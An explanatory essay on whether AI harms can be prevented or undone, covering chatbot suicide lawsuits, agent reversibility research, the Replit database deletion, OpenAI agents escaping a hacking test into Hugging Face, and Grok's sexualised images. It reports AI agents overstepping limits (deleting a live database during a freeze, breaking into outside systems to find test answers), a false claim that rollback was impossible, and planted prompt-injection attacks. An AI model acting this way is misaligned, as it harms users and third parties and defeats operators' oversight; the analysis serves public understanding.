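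State governments have taken a different approach. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, especially to parents. A state that sues over misleading claims can probably win without proving what caused any particular death.

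### What the figure of 1.2 million people counts

In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations that include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.15% show signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These groups overlap, so the shares cannot be added.

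ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, so the Australian Psychological Society converted the first share into people:

800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000

This is an estimate of how many people talked to ChatGPT in a way that suggested suicidal plans, whatever the reason for their distress. Many would have been just as distressed without ChatGPT, and some may have received a good answer and called a friend. The estimate covers a single week, so the total over a year would be higher unless the same people appeared every week.

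The detection method makes errors as well. OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases. Suppose 800,000 of the 800 million users have suicidal plans and the system finds 90% of them, or 720,000. If it also wrongly flags 0.06% of everyone else, that adds about 480,000 people. The total flagged is again 1.2 million, but two fifths of those people have no such plans, and the system misses 80,000 people who do.

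These errors affect what a company can safely do with a flag. If OpenAI sent the police to everyone flagged in this example, it would send them to 480,000 people a week by mistake. A less intrusive response, such as showing a crisis line number, does little harm when the flag is wrong.

### Whether the chatbot caused the harm

Heavy chatbot use may worsen a person's distress, but distressed people may also use chatbots more, and a third factor, such as losing a job, may increase both. Chatbots may also help some people. OpenAI believes that ChatGPT can give people a supportive space to work through their feelings and guide them towards friends, family or a doctor.

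Comparing heavy and light users can mislead. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 users were already distressed before they tried a chatbot, and that the chatbot has no effect on anyone. Suppose also that 40% of the distressed people become heavy users, compared with 10% of the others.

| | Distressed | Not distressed | Share distressed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Heavy users | 40 | 90 | 31% |
| Light users | 60 | 810 | 7% |

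Heavy users are more than four times as likely to be distressed, even though the chatbot harmed nobody. A one-time survey of people's mood and chatbot use cannot distinguish this case from one in which the chatbot caused all the distress.

A psychiatrist's report on one patient can establish the order of events. If delusions began after months of heavy chatbot use, repeated the chatbot's phrases and faded when the patient stopped using it, the chatbot probably played some part. Such reports are valuable for spotting a new problem early, but they cannot show how common it is or what would have happened to the patient without the chatbot.

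The lawsuits have similar limits. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026 after philosophical conversations with ChatGPT. His family's lawyers say he had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. If that is right, pre-existing illness is less likely to explain his death than some of the other deaths, but families and police can miss an illness that a teenager hides.

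Studies that measure people's mental health before they start using a chatbot, and then follow them over time, would provide stronger evidence. A randomised trial would be better still. Researchers could not ethically give vulnerable people a version they believed to be worse, but a company that expects a new safeguard to help could give it to a random half of its users first and compare the two groups.

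Trials can measure distress, dependence or delusional thinking, but deaths are usually too rare for them to measure. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year and that using a chatbot raises this to 11. A year-long trial would need more than 16 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, yet among 800 million users it would amount to 8,000 additional deaths a year. If the chatbot instead lowered the rate to 9, it would prevent 8,000 deaths a year, and the trial would need to be nearly as large. Neither a few dozen lawsuits nor the absence of a visible rise in suicides can therefore show whether chatbots raise or lower the suicide rate.

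Researchers can also use sudden changes that a company makes for other reasons. OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o was in use for only about five days. If researchers could link usage records to medical records, with patients' consent, they could check whether crises increased more among ChatGPT users that week than among other people. But five days may be too short for an illness to develop. A lasting change, such as a new age limit, would allow a better comparison because researchers could compare users just below the limit with users just above it.

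### How the fixes compare with the dates of the deaths

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2024 | Sewell Setzer dies |
| May 2024 | OpenAI releases GPT-4o, allegedly despite internal warnings |
| October 2024 | Megan Garcia sues Character.AI |
| April 2025 | Adam Raine dies |
| August 2025 | The Raines sue, and OpenAI announces planned safeguards the same day |
| October 2025 | OpenAI reports results for a retrained model |
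| Late 2025 | Character.AI raises its minimum age from 13 to 18 |
| April 2026 | Mathias Habib dies |

OpenAI reported a retrained model two months after the Raines sued, which is fairly quick, but F in the formula for total harm starts when the fault does. If staff warned the company before it released GPT-4o, the fault was active for well over a year before the retraining. Garcia's suit had also made the danger public six months before Adam Raine died, although it concerned another company's product. Character.AI raised its age limit more than a year and a half after Setzer's death.

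A plan for new safeguards takes more than a day to write, so OpenAI had probably begun some of the work before the Raines sued. Still, both companies made their most visible changes after a death became public. This is a serious problem for the policy of releasing a model and fixing it while people use it, because the developer may learn about a flaw from a harm that nobody can reverse.

### What the later safeguards changed

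In September 2025 OpenAI set out a 120-day plan to strengthen protections for teenagers, let users add trusted contacts, and move some conversations with signs of acute distress to models that follow safety rules more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). The company then retrained ChatGPT's default model with help from more than 170 clinicians.

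OpenAI used an automated test to score the old and new versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area. It also had clinicians compare the new version's answers with those of GPT-4o.

| Area | Acceptable answers, GPT-5 before retraining | Acceptable answers, GPT-5 after retraining | Fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 52% |
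| Psychosis and mania | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 42% |

OpenAI estimated that undesired answers in real use fell by 65% to 80%, depending on the area. The clinicians' results are the most persuasive because they did not depend on an automated grader, but they show a smaller improvement. Two clinicians judging the same answer agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI used the same detailed guides to train the model and to define a good answer, so the automated scores partly measure how well the model learned OpenAI's rules. None of the tests measured whether fewer people came to harm.

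Long conversations matter especially because several suits describe months of use. OpenAI reports that its newest models at the time were more than 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. If each conversation had a 5% chance of failing, independently of the others, a person who had 20 of them would have a 64% chance of at least one failure. The tests were deliberately harder than ordinary use, so the real failure rate is probably lower, but the average conversation is still a poor guide to the risk for someone in a long crisis.

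Mathias Habib died about six months after OpenAI reported these improvements. According to his family's suit, he began expressing suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT in late March 2026, and the chatbot did not end the conversation or alert emergency services. If so, the newer safeguards failed him, though one case cannot show how often they fail. The suit also describes conversations that started with a book about a Roman emperor and gradually became dark, so a system that looks for explicit statements might have detected the danger late.

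Character.AI introduced its age limit after Garcia's suit, further suits and investigations by state attorneys general, according to Tech Justice Law. The limit goes further than retraining because children who are kept off a chatbot cannot get bad answers from it. But the company has to identify which users are children, and the limit does not protect adults. The psychiatrist Joe Pierre told Psychiatric Times (2026) that at least ten suits against OpenAI and Character.AI were known by the end of 2025, involving six adults and four minors. Parental controls depend on a parent seeing a reason to use them, and Mathias Habib's father said the family had not been worried about ChatGPT.

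### What damages and settlements can repair

Compensation helps survivors most, because it can pay for psychiatric treatment and replace wages lost during months of illness. If Hill and Works recover fully, it could return them close to their earlier position. It cannot restore their health if the damage lasts, though it can still pay for care and make life easier.

After a death, compensation serves other purposes. The complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* includes a wrongful-death claim for the family's own loss and a survival action, which continues the claim that Adam Raine could have brought himself. A payment can cover a funeral or support relatives who depended on the person. A family may also value it as an acknowledgement that a company did wrong, although a company can settle without admitting anything.

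Lawsuits can protect other people as well. The estate in the Connecticut case wants a court to order OpenAI to pay damages and install safeguards in ChatGPT, according to Fortune (2025). The prospect of damages also gives companies a reason to act earlier, but this incentive is weak if few families sue. Many relatives may never learn that the person they lost had been talking to a chatbot. If one family in ten sues and wins $10 million, a company's expected payment is only $1 million per death.

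A settlement brings a family money sooner and spares them a trial in which lawyers might read their child's private conversations aloud. But without a trial, the public may not learn what employees knew before a release, and experts may not get to examine complete chat histories alongside medical records, which would be some of the best available evidence of whether a chatbot caused harm in a particular case. The court documents on the Character.AI settlements did not disclose the terms, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026), so other parents cannot tell from them whether the company promised to change anything.

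## Whether the actions of AI agents can be reversed

A chatbot mostly causes harm through what people do after reading its answers, but an agent can delete a file, cancel an order or pay a bill itself, sometimes hundreds of steps before anyone checks its work. How much can be reversed depends on which steps the agent took and what someone saved beforehand.

### Resetting the agent and restoring the world

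Suppose an agent pays a $900 invoice and then gets stuck on its next task, so its operator resets it to a point before the payment. The reset erases the agent's record of the payment but doesn't return the money. When the agent restarts, it finds the invoice still on its list and pays it again.

After a reset, an agent can therefore repeat a harm that the reset failed to undo. Waghmare and Sufi describe one remedy, which is to keep a record of irreversible effects and preserve it through the reset, so that the agent doesn't produce them twice.

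Correcting the agent without repairing its surroundings also works badly. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves both the state of the environment and the agent's working history before every action. If a second model judges that the attempt is failing, the system restores both to the latest save that would remove the cause of the failure. It keeps general lessons, such as which route was blocked, but drops claims that the rollback has made false, such as that the agent is holding a key. This raised average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points. But the tests used environments that the system could restore, and a bank account or somebody else's inbox can rarely be restored in this way.

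### Four kinds of action

*Revisable by Design* sorts an agent's actions by what they do to the outside world.

| Kind of action | Everyday example | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | Looking up a train time | Nothing to undo |
| Reversible | Creating a file | Delete the file |
| Compensable | Booking a train ticket | Cancel it and lose the fee |
| Irreversible | Deleting the only copy of a photo | No remedy at a bearable cost |

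The paper argues that a more intelligent agent cannot make its past actions easier to undo, since planning cannot unsend an email. Better tools can help, such as a cancel function added by a booking service. An operator can also arrange the work so that irreversible steps come last. For instance, an agent planning a holiday can compare hotels and draft the whole itinerary before it pays for anything.

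The paper also proposes a rule for agents to follow when users change their minds partway through a task. The agent finds its earliest action that conflicts with the new instructions, undoes or compensates for everything from that point on, and keeps the work before it. In 1,008 runs with the DeepSeek-V3 model, this gave results about as good as starting again and wasted less than a tenth as many steps. The tools were simulated, so the experiment didn't measure how often real cancellations succeed.

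The same kind of action can be compensable or irreversible depending on its content. *Revisable by Design* counts a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction, while Waghmare and Sufi count it as irreversible because an outsider has received the information. A correction is enough if the email gave the wrong time for a meeting, but it can't undo the disclosure of everyone's salaries.

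### How many tools have an undo

Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 agent tools from 20 programs that connect agents to services such as databases, browsers and payment systems. They added a fifth class for changes that are hard to recover from, usually because another person has to help.

| Class | Tools | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| No effect | 333 | 62.1% |
| Restorable | 31 | 5.8% |
| Compensable | 18 | 3.4% |
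| Hard to recover from | 39 | 7.3% |
| Irreversible | 115 | 21.5% |

Most of the tools only read information. Of the 203 that change something, 57% are classed as irreversible and 15% as restorable. These figures count tools, not how often agents use them. An agent may read a thousand files for every message it sends.

The ratings are uncertain. The researchers drafted them with help from AI, and Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148. Only 75 ratings matched the draft, while 67 were more severe and six were less severe. Of the 31 tools rated restorable in the draft, Sufi gave the same rating to just one. The differences arose partly over how to treat the chance that an outsider had seen the change, and over who would have to carry out the recovery.

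This was not an independent check, because Sufi is one of the authors and approved most of the ratings in batches after an AI proposed them. Still, the disagreements are so one-sided that the draft probably overstates how much an agent can undo.

### Snapshots, compensation and approval

A snapshot is a copy of the state that a system saves before the agent acts. The system has to confirm that the copy exists before it allows the action. If it can't confirm this, it should treat the action as irreversible.

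Restoring a snapshot can destroy other people's work. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, a colleague edited a file after an agent had edited it, and restoring the original file erased the colleague's changes in every test. A more careful method compared the original, the agent's version and the current version. It removed only the agent's edit when the colleague had changed a different paragraph, and left the file unchanged for a person to resolve when both had changed the same line.

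The database experiments had the same problem. An agent created a table, and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table then returned the database to exactly its original state, so the recovery was perfect by that measure, but the new row was lost. A recovery test therefore has to check both whether the mistake is gone and whether later legitimate work survived.

Whether an undo worked also depended on small details. In Git, a system that records versions of software, the standard way to undo a saved change restored the files but lost the record of a merge in progress. Reopening a closed browser tab brought back unsaved text from a simple text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and all three lost text in a richer editor. Rating "close a tab" as reversible therefore requires knowing the page and the browser.

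The researchers chose small artificial files and drafts to test particular claims about undoing. People and agents made their changes one at a time. Waghmare and Sufi therefore say the results do not establish how often recovery works in real use, or that their classes reduce harm.

When no exact undo exists, an agent can take a compensating action. Database designers have long handled lengthy jobs this way, by giving each step a counter-step. If an agent books a flight and a hotel and then finds no rental car, it cancels the hotel and then the flight. The traveller may lose $40 in fees, which is usually better than paying for a useless trip.

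When no later step can acceptably undo an action, the remaining option is to delay it. The agent prepares the payment or email, and the system holds it in a queue until a person approves it. Until then, it can be cancelled with almost no consequences.

### Why long tasks are hard to undo completely

Even very reliable undo methods add up badly over a long task. If an agent takes 100 actions, and each can be undone with a probability of 0.99 independently of the others, the chance of undoing all of them is

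0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If each action independently has a 99% chance of being reversible, the chance that an operator can undo all of them is about 90% for ten actions and about 0.004% for 1,000. To have a 90% chance of undoing all of 100 actions, the operator would need about a 99.9% chance of undoing each one. If any action is certain to be irreversible, the chance of undoing them all is zero.

An agent's actions are often not independent. If an agent makes 100 edits to files in one folder, and one backup with a 99% chance of working covers the whole folder, the chance of undoing everything is 99%. On average, one edit can't be undone, the same as if each edit had its own undo method with a 99% chance of working. With separate methods, the operator will often be unable to undo one or two edits, while with the shared backup there is a 1% chance of being unable to undo all 100. Which is worse depends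 on whether the business can manage without the entire folder.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety gate that looks for a way to undo each change before an AI agent makes it. The gate gives a sequence of actions the score of its lowest-scoring step, so 100 steps that each score 0.99 also score 0.99 together, well above the gate's threshold of 0.80. This isn't a mathematical mistake, because the scores are people's ratings of how recoverable an action is. But an operator who read them as probabilities would be far too confident that a long task could be undone.

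### The deleted database at Replit

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with an AI agent from the software company Replit. Although Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes, the agent deleted the live database, including data on more than 1,200 executives and more than 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025).

Lemkin then received a message from Replit's tool that a rollback was impossible because every version of the database was gone, according to posts that LatestLY reproduced. The message was wrong. Vanlightly, a software blogger, recounts that Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and recovered the data.

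The data survived because Replit's platform had stored an earlier version. If Lemkin had believed the agent's claim that the data could not be recovered, he might have spent weeks rebuilding records that still existed. If the agent had been able to delete the saved versions too, its claim might have been true. Operators should therefore keep backups where the agent cannot change them, and check those backups directly instead of asking the agent.

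Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and offered Lemkin a refund. According to SFist (2025), the company also announced that it would separate development databases from live ones and improve its rollback. The separation should make such deletions rarer. Better rollback helps when one still happens, but it cannot restore data entered after the last save.

### The aftermath of the break-in at Hugging Face

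In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the test's answers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the agents had reached some internal datasets and several credentials used by its services. Hugging Face later said they had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI (2026) said its models had taken test solutions from Hugging Face's live database and had used accounts on four other services, one to relay traffic and another to store data.

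Hugging Face could restore most of its systems. It closed the flaws that the agents had used, replaced the affected credentials and rebuilt the compromised machines. It found no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets. Rob T. Lee, who helped write a study of the incident, writes on the website of the security training organisation SANS that the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. The agents had left fragments of test code throughout the systems, and investigators could not distinguish these fragments from real malware. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry group that published the study, advises other companies to practise such rapid rebuilding before they need it.

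Rebuilding a server works well because any clean copy will do, and replacing a stolen key also works. Neither can make the five customer datasets secret again. The stolen test answers are less sensitive, but a test is less useful once its answers have leaked.

Hugging Face was fortunate that the agents belonged to a company that came forward and cooperated. OpenAI says it has deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved, and it could delete any copies of the data it finds on its own systems, which a criminal gang would not do. But the agents had used public websites for pasting text and capturing web requests, as well as the outside account for storing data, so it would be difficult to prove that no copy remains.

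California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. The state calls the Hugging Face hack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). It also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem every major AI company has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

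The lawsuit is mostly about preventing another incident. The state wants a court to order OpenAI to end the alleged practices, give up any profits from them and return any money it obtained improperly. It also wants a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities, so the total depends on what counts as a violation. If the court counted 80 incidents, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted a million users misled about safety, they would total $5 billion. Penalties might make OpenAI more careful, but they would not make the datasets confidential again.

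### What approvals and delays cost

After the break-in, OpenAI introduced strict controls on its research systems "at the cost of research velocity". It also paused some training projects while it improved security, according to IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026). A company that runs agents every day faces a smaller slowdown each time it makes one wait for permission.

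Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs of an agent on tasks such as customer service and office work to estimate how often it would have to stop for approval. Their rule required approval before any action that was not at least restorable, and before actions that might leak what the agent had read. In 1,209 ordinary runs, the agent would have needed approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. Of the 770 ordinary runs that originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without an interruption.

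The replay also included attacks, in which someone had planted malicious instructions for the agent to find. The researchers could trace 29 successful attacks to a particular action, and the rule would have paused all 29. A simpler rule requiring approval before every change would have paused 18, with only nine fewer requests for approval in the ordinary runs. The first rule would have paused 11 more only because it treats a visit to a web page as a possible leak, since an agent can send information out in the web address. Nobody approved or refused any actions in the replay, so its results don't measure how much harm either rule would prevent.

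A rough calculation shows when such approvals are worth their cost. If each takes one minute of work by someone who earns $60 an hour, 1.57 approvals per run cost $1.57. For a mistake that would cost $500, the approvals are worth paying for if they prevent at least one mistake in about 318 runs. For a mistake that would cost $5, they would have to prevent one in about every three runs, and it would be cheaper to let the agent make the mistake and pay for it.

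This assumes that the person reads each request. If people approve half of them without looking, the $500 mistake has to be twice as common for the approvals to pay for themselves. Sufi's review is a small example of the danger. At least one of the AI's proposed ratings was wrong. The AI listed a browser tool as having no effect and overlooked an option for naming an output file.

An automatic gate that blocks risky actions saves people's time but can stop useful work. Kang and colleagues tested their gate with six models on simulated airline, retail and telecom tasks, and scores improved in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and task type. One small model's average score on the airline tasks rose from 0.351 to 0.462, while the larger gpt-oss-120B's score on the retail tasks fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The better models often lost the most, perhaps because the gate blocked many steps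 they would have got right. The scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, so they may understate the gate's benefit. Blocking an action can also do harm, for example when a customer doesn't get a refund they are owed.

Delaying an action is less disruptive than refusing it, but a delay helps only if someone or something checks the action in the meantime. In the invented case of the payment assistant, the first customer complained after five days, so holding every payment for one day would have protected customers only if the bank had used that day to compare names with account numbers. All these controls also depend on the agent being unable to get around them, which is harder to ensure as models improve.

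People would probably spend the least time supervising an agent if it worked freely wherever a tested backup exists and saved its irreversible steps for approval at the end. A bookkeeper could then approve 20 payments from one list instead of answering 20 separate requests. But the list has to be short enough to read, because a wrong account number is easier to miss among 200 payments than among 20.

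## Whether AI-generated images and falsehoods can be removed

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, published its images as soon as it made them, whereas an operator can hold an agent's payment until somebody approves it. People on Musk's social network X can address Grok in a public thread, and it replies there. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) point out in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* that making and spreading a sexual fake used to take four steps: finding a tool, getting a photo of the victim, generating the image in private and posting it somewhere. On X, one public request could do all of this.

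### The copies of one image

Suppose a woman posts a holiday photo on X, and a stranger asks Grok to put her in a transparent bikini. Grok posts the result. Forty people share it with X's repost button and ten save it to their phones. One of the ten crops it and uploads it to X again, and another puts it on a forum under her name. A month later someone sends a saved copy to her employer.

| Copy | xAI changes Grok | X deletes Grok's post | A search engine delists the page |
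|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's post and the button reposts | Stays | Disappears | Harder to find |
| Cropped copy uploaded to X | Stays | Stays unless X recognises it | Harder to find |
| Copy on the forum | Stays | Stays | Harder to find |
| Copies on phones and in private chats | Stay | Stay | No effect |
| New image requested tomorrow | Prevented if the safeguard works | No effect | No effect |

Deleting a post by Grok also removes reposts made with the repost button, because they only point to the original, but an uploaded copy is a separate file and stays online. Removing a page from a search engine's results leaves the page itself online, so people can still reach it through a link or another search engine.

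### How many images Grok made

xAI added image editing to Grok on X in December 2025. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, then took a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made over about 11 days from December 29. With help from AI, it classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised. Grok had made about 4.6 million images in that time, so CCDH estimated the total at 3 million, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The sample also included 101 sexualised images of children, which scales up to about 23,000.

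Sampling error could shift the first estimate by only about 30,000 in either direction. The estimate for children is based on far fewer images, and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 19,000 to 28,000. Misclassified images could be a larger source of error than sampling in both estimates.

The New York Times (2026) estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. It used one AI model to find images of women among 525,000 that Grok had posted and another to judge whether they were sexual, and reporters checked a selection by hand. The estimate is lower than the other count partly because it left out men and covered a shorter period. Neither count measures how many different people the images showed, or how many of them had consented.

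### What xAI's restrictions changed

On January 9, 2026, xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, which critics called "insulting" (Nolan, 2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*). Non-subscribers could still make images in the separate Grok app, which does not post them publicly, according to TechSpot.

On January 14, X announced that Grok would no longer edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. It also said it would block users from generating such images where they are illegal, according to DW. The next day, The Washington Times (2026) cited several reports that the editing block was not yet working. Grok's separate app reportedly continued to undress people in images, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

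Fontana and colleagues measured how often Grok was still producing sexualised images of real people on X between February 19 and March 27. They collected about 2 million public conversations with Grok and were able to examine 50,041 in which it had produced an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as containing sexualised images of real people made on request, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526, or about 3% of the conversations examined. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person shown, so those images may have been consensual.

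The restrictions probably helped a good deal, but the fall from 65% to 3% doesn't measure the size of their effect, because the two figures count different things. CCDH counted sexualised images of any kind, while Fontana and colleagues counted only cases where a user had explicitly asked for one of a real person and Grok had complied. Fontana and colleagues also had to leave out 1,436 conversations whose images were no longer available, perhaps because X had removed some of them.

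Nine users accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases, so banning them could have prevented many new images, at least until they opened other accounts.

In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found old explicit AI-generated images still on the Grok platform.

Regulators acted quickly but have been slow to reach decisions. In January, California's attorney general opened an investigation and several countries blocked Grok or began their own inquiries, according to LexisNexis' *Musk's Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026). The European Commission opened a formal case against X. Britain's regulator, Ofcom, began investigating in January, and by October had only reached the stage of deciding whether X broke the law, according to The News International's *UK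 media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The same article cites a Reuters finding that Grok still made sexualised images even when users said the people in them had not consented.

Minnesota went further and banned "nudification" technology. In July, xAI sued to block the ban. Masnick (2026), in *nudify*, condemns such tools but thinks the law is clearly unconstitutional because it is so broad. If the ban survives, it could prevent new images, but it would not remove existing ones.

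### How image fingerprints work

To find copies of a known image, a platform computes a fingerprint, or hash, of the file and compares it with the fingerprints of other uploads. An ordinary hash changes completely if one pixel changes, so platforms also use perceptual hashes, which are similar for images that look similar.

A simple perceptual hash shrinks a picture to eight rows of nine grey squares. It compares each square with the one to its right and records a 1 if the left square is brighter and a 0 otherwise. Each row gives eight comparisons, so the fingerprint has 64 digits. Saving the picture at lower quality might change three digits, but mirroring or heavily cropping it might change 30, about as many as differ between two unrelated pictures.

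The platform has to choose how many digits can differ between matching fingerprints. If fingerprints of unrelated pictures were random, a limit of 10 would wrongly match about one pair in 100 million, so a search through a billion pictures would produce about 10 false matches. Raising the limit to 16 would catch more altered copies but produce about 39,000 false matches. Real systems use better fingerprints, but raising the limit still produces more false matches as it catches more altered copies.

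Anyone who still has the woman's holiday photo can also use an image generator to make another version with a new pose or costume, and the new image will have a different fingerprint. In a fifth of the cases that Fontana and colleagues confirmed, the user had asked for a change of pose or angle.

Platforms can share an image's fingerprint without sharing the image itself, which lets other platforms block the image before anyone reports it there. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) encourages platforms to share fingerprints with services such as StopNCII.org, according to Digital Watch's *FTC guidance sets out platform duties under Take It Down Act*. But computing a fingerprint requires the image file, which a victim may not have even if they know the image is circulating.

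Images shared privately are harder to remove. Indicator, a publication about online deception, notes that many sexual fakes circulate in private groups through disappearing messages that victims cannot see. End-to-end encryption also prevents the platform from seeing them. Instagram recently removed this encryption from its messages, which makes detection easier, but *Mapping the Burden* (Harlan, Jo and Crockett, 2026) points out that victims fleeing a violent partner may depend on encrypted messages for their safety.

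### The 48-hour rule

The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 19, 2026, it has also required platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to remove "known identical copies". Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) notes that the meaning of "reasonable efforts" is unclear. The FTC can seek penalties of $53,088 per violation.

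An earlier experiment on X suggests that legal pressure gets images removed. For *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues posted AI-generated nudes and reported some as copyright violations and others as non-consensual nudity. X removed all the images reported for copyright within 25 hours, but none of those reported as nudity for more than three weeks. The new law gives nudity reports some of the force that copyright reports already had.

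The first checks under the new law mostly examined whether people can file a request. Indicator looked at 16 platforms and found some way to report sexual fakes on all but Apple's App Store. On May 20 the FTC warned a dozen companies that they did not seem to be complying. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026) describes them as "nudify" websites. A working form is necessary but is weak evidence that platforms remove images on time. The Act does not require platforms to publish removal figures, and Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* urged them to do so voluntarily.

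The 48 hours begin with the request, not the upload. Suppose an image gets half its lifetime views on the first day, half of the remainder on the second, and so on. If the woman finds it after three days and the platform takes two more, people have already seen it

1 − (1/2)⁵ ≈ 97%

as often as they ever would have. Removal within a day of posting would have prevented half the views.

Harlan and colleagues found that during review, X and TikTok hide a reported image only from the person who reported it. Hiding it from everyone seems better, because a platform can restore an image it hid by mistake but cannot undo people having seen one it left up.

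Hiding images on request can also do harm. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, told Indicator that the law's short deadline and large fines encourage platforms to remove images without checking them. She worries that people will misuse the law against sex workers, trans people and political speech. Even a few days' removal can matter, because a political image loses most of its value if it returns after the election. Fast human review would help both the people depicted and those whose posts are wrongly removed, but it is expensive.

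Some sites don't cooperate. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) examined three forums. One appeared to ignore removal requests, while another generally complied. On the third, 4chan, posts vanish within days, probably before a request could take effect. By then, people may have saved the images. New US regulation did not reduce activity on the forums, although the study appeared before the 48-hour rule took effect. Governments can shut down a whole site, and in June the US Justice Department announced that it had seized the domain names of several, according to ZwillGen's *TAKE IT DOWN Compliance* (2026). But *It Takes a Forum* (2026) cites research showing that removing content from one platform tends to move it to others.

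### Why corrections work only in part

People may still remember an image or a false claim after every copy has been removed. A correction can reach some of the people who saw a false claim, but they may keep relying on it even after accepting that it was wrong. Psychologists call this the continued-influence effect.

In an experiment described in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (Johnson and Seifert, 1994), people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report attributed the fire to paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still used the paint and gas to explain the smoke and explosions. They did so less when the correction offered another cause, such as arson.

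On average, a false claim has only a small influence on people after it is corrected. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants. The remaining influence was a correlation of about 0.05, or a tenth of a standard deviation. This means about 54% of people who had seen a false claim and its correction would lean further towards the claim than the typical person who had seen neither. The influence was stronger if people had seen the claim repeatedly or the correction came later, which is a reason to correct AI-generated falsehoods early.

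In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026), participants watched a fake video of a person confessing to wrongdoing. A specific warning beforehand that the video was fake reduced its influence, but many people still relied on it when judging guilt, including some who believed the warning. This is worrying because a warning in advance should be easier to use than a correction days later. The result also suggests that labelling a sexual image "AI-generated" may not fully protect the person shown, though the experiments did not test such images.

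### Material in later training data

Developers collect training data from the web, so a fake image or false article can end up in a later model. Removing it from the dataset is fairly easy if someone can identify it. In 2023 David Thiel of Stanford University found more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse through links in LAION-5B, a public list of more than 5 billion images. Removing AI fakes would involve the same work, though these images were not AI fakes. LAION withdrew the list and in 2024 published a new version without 2,236 suspect links. People who had downloaded the old list still had it, and the new version did not change models developers had already trained.

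AI-written text is harder to identify. Suppose AI wrote 300 million of a billion documents, and a detector catches 95% of those but wrongly discards 5% of the human ones. The filtered data would still contain 15 million AI documents and would have lost 35 million human ones. Once a model has been trained on the material, the developer has to retrain it or try unlearning, which often hides what the model learned without removing it.

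The damage to later models need not keep growing. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) found that when each model learned mainly from the previous one's output, rare material disappeared first and quality then declined. But *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) found that keeping the original human data and adding the AI data to it avoided this collapse. An archive from before AI text became common therefore works somewhat like a backup, although it contains nothing about later events.

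### Repairing the injury to the person shown

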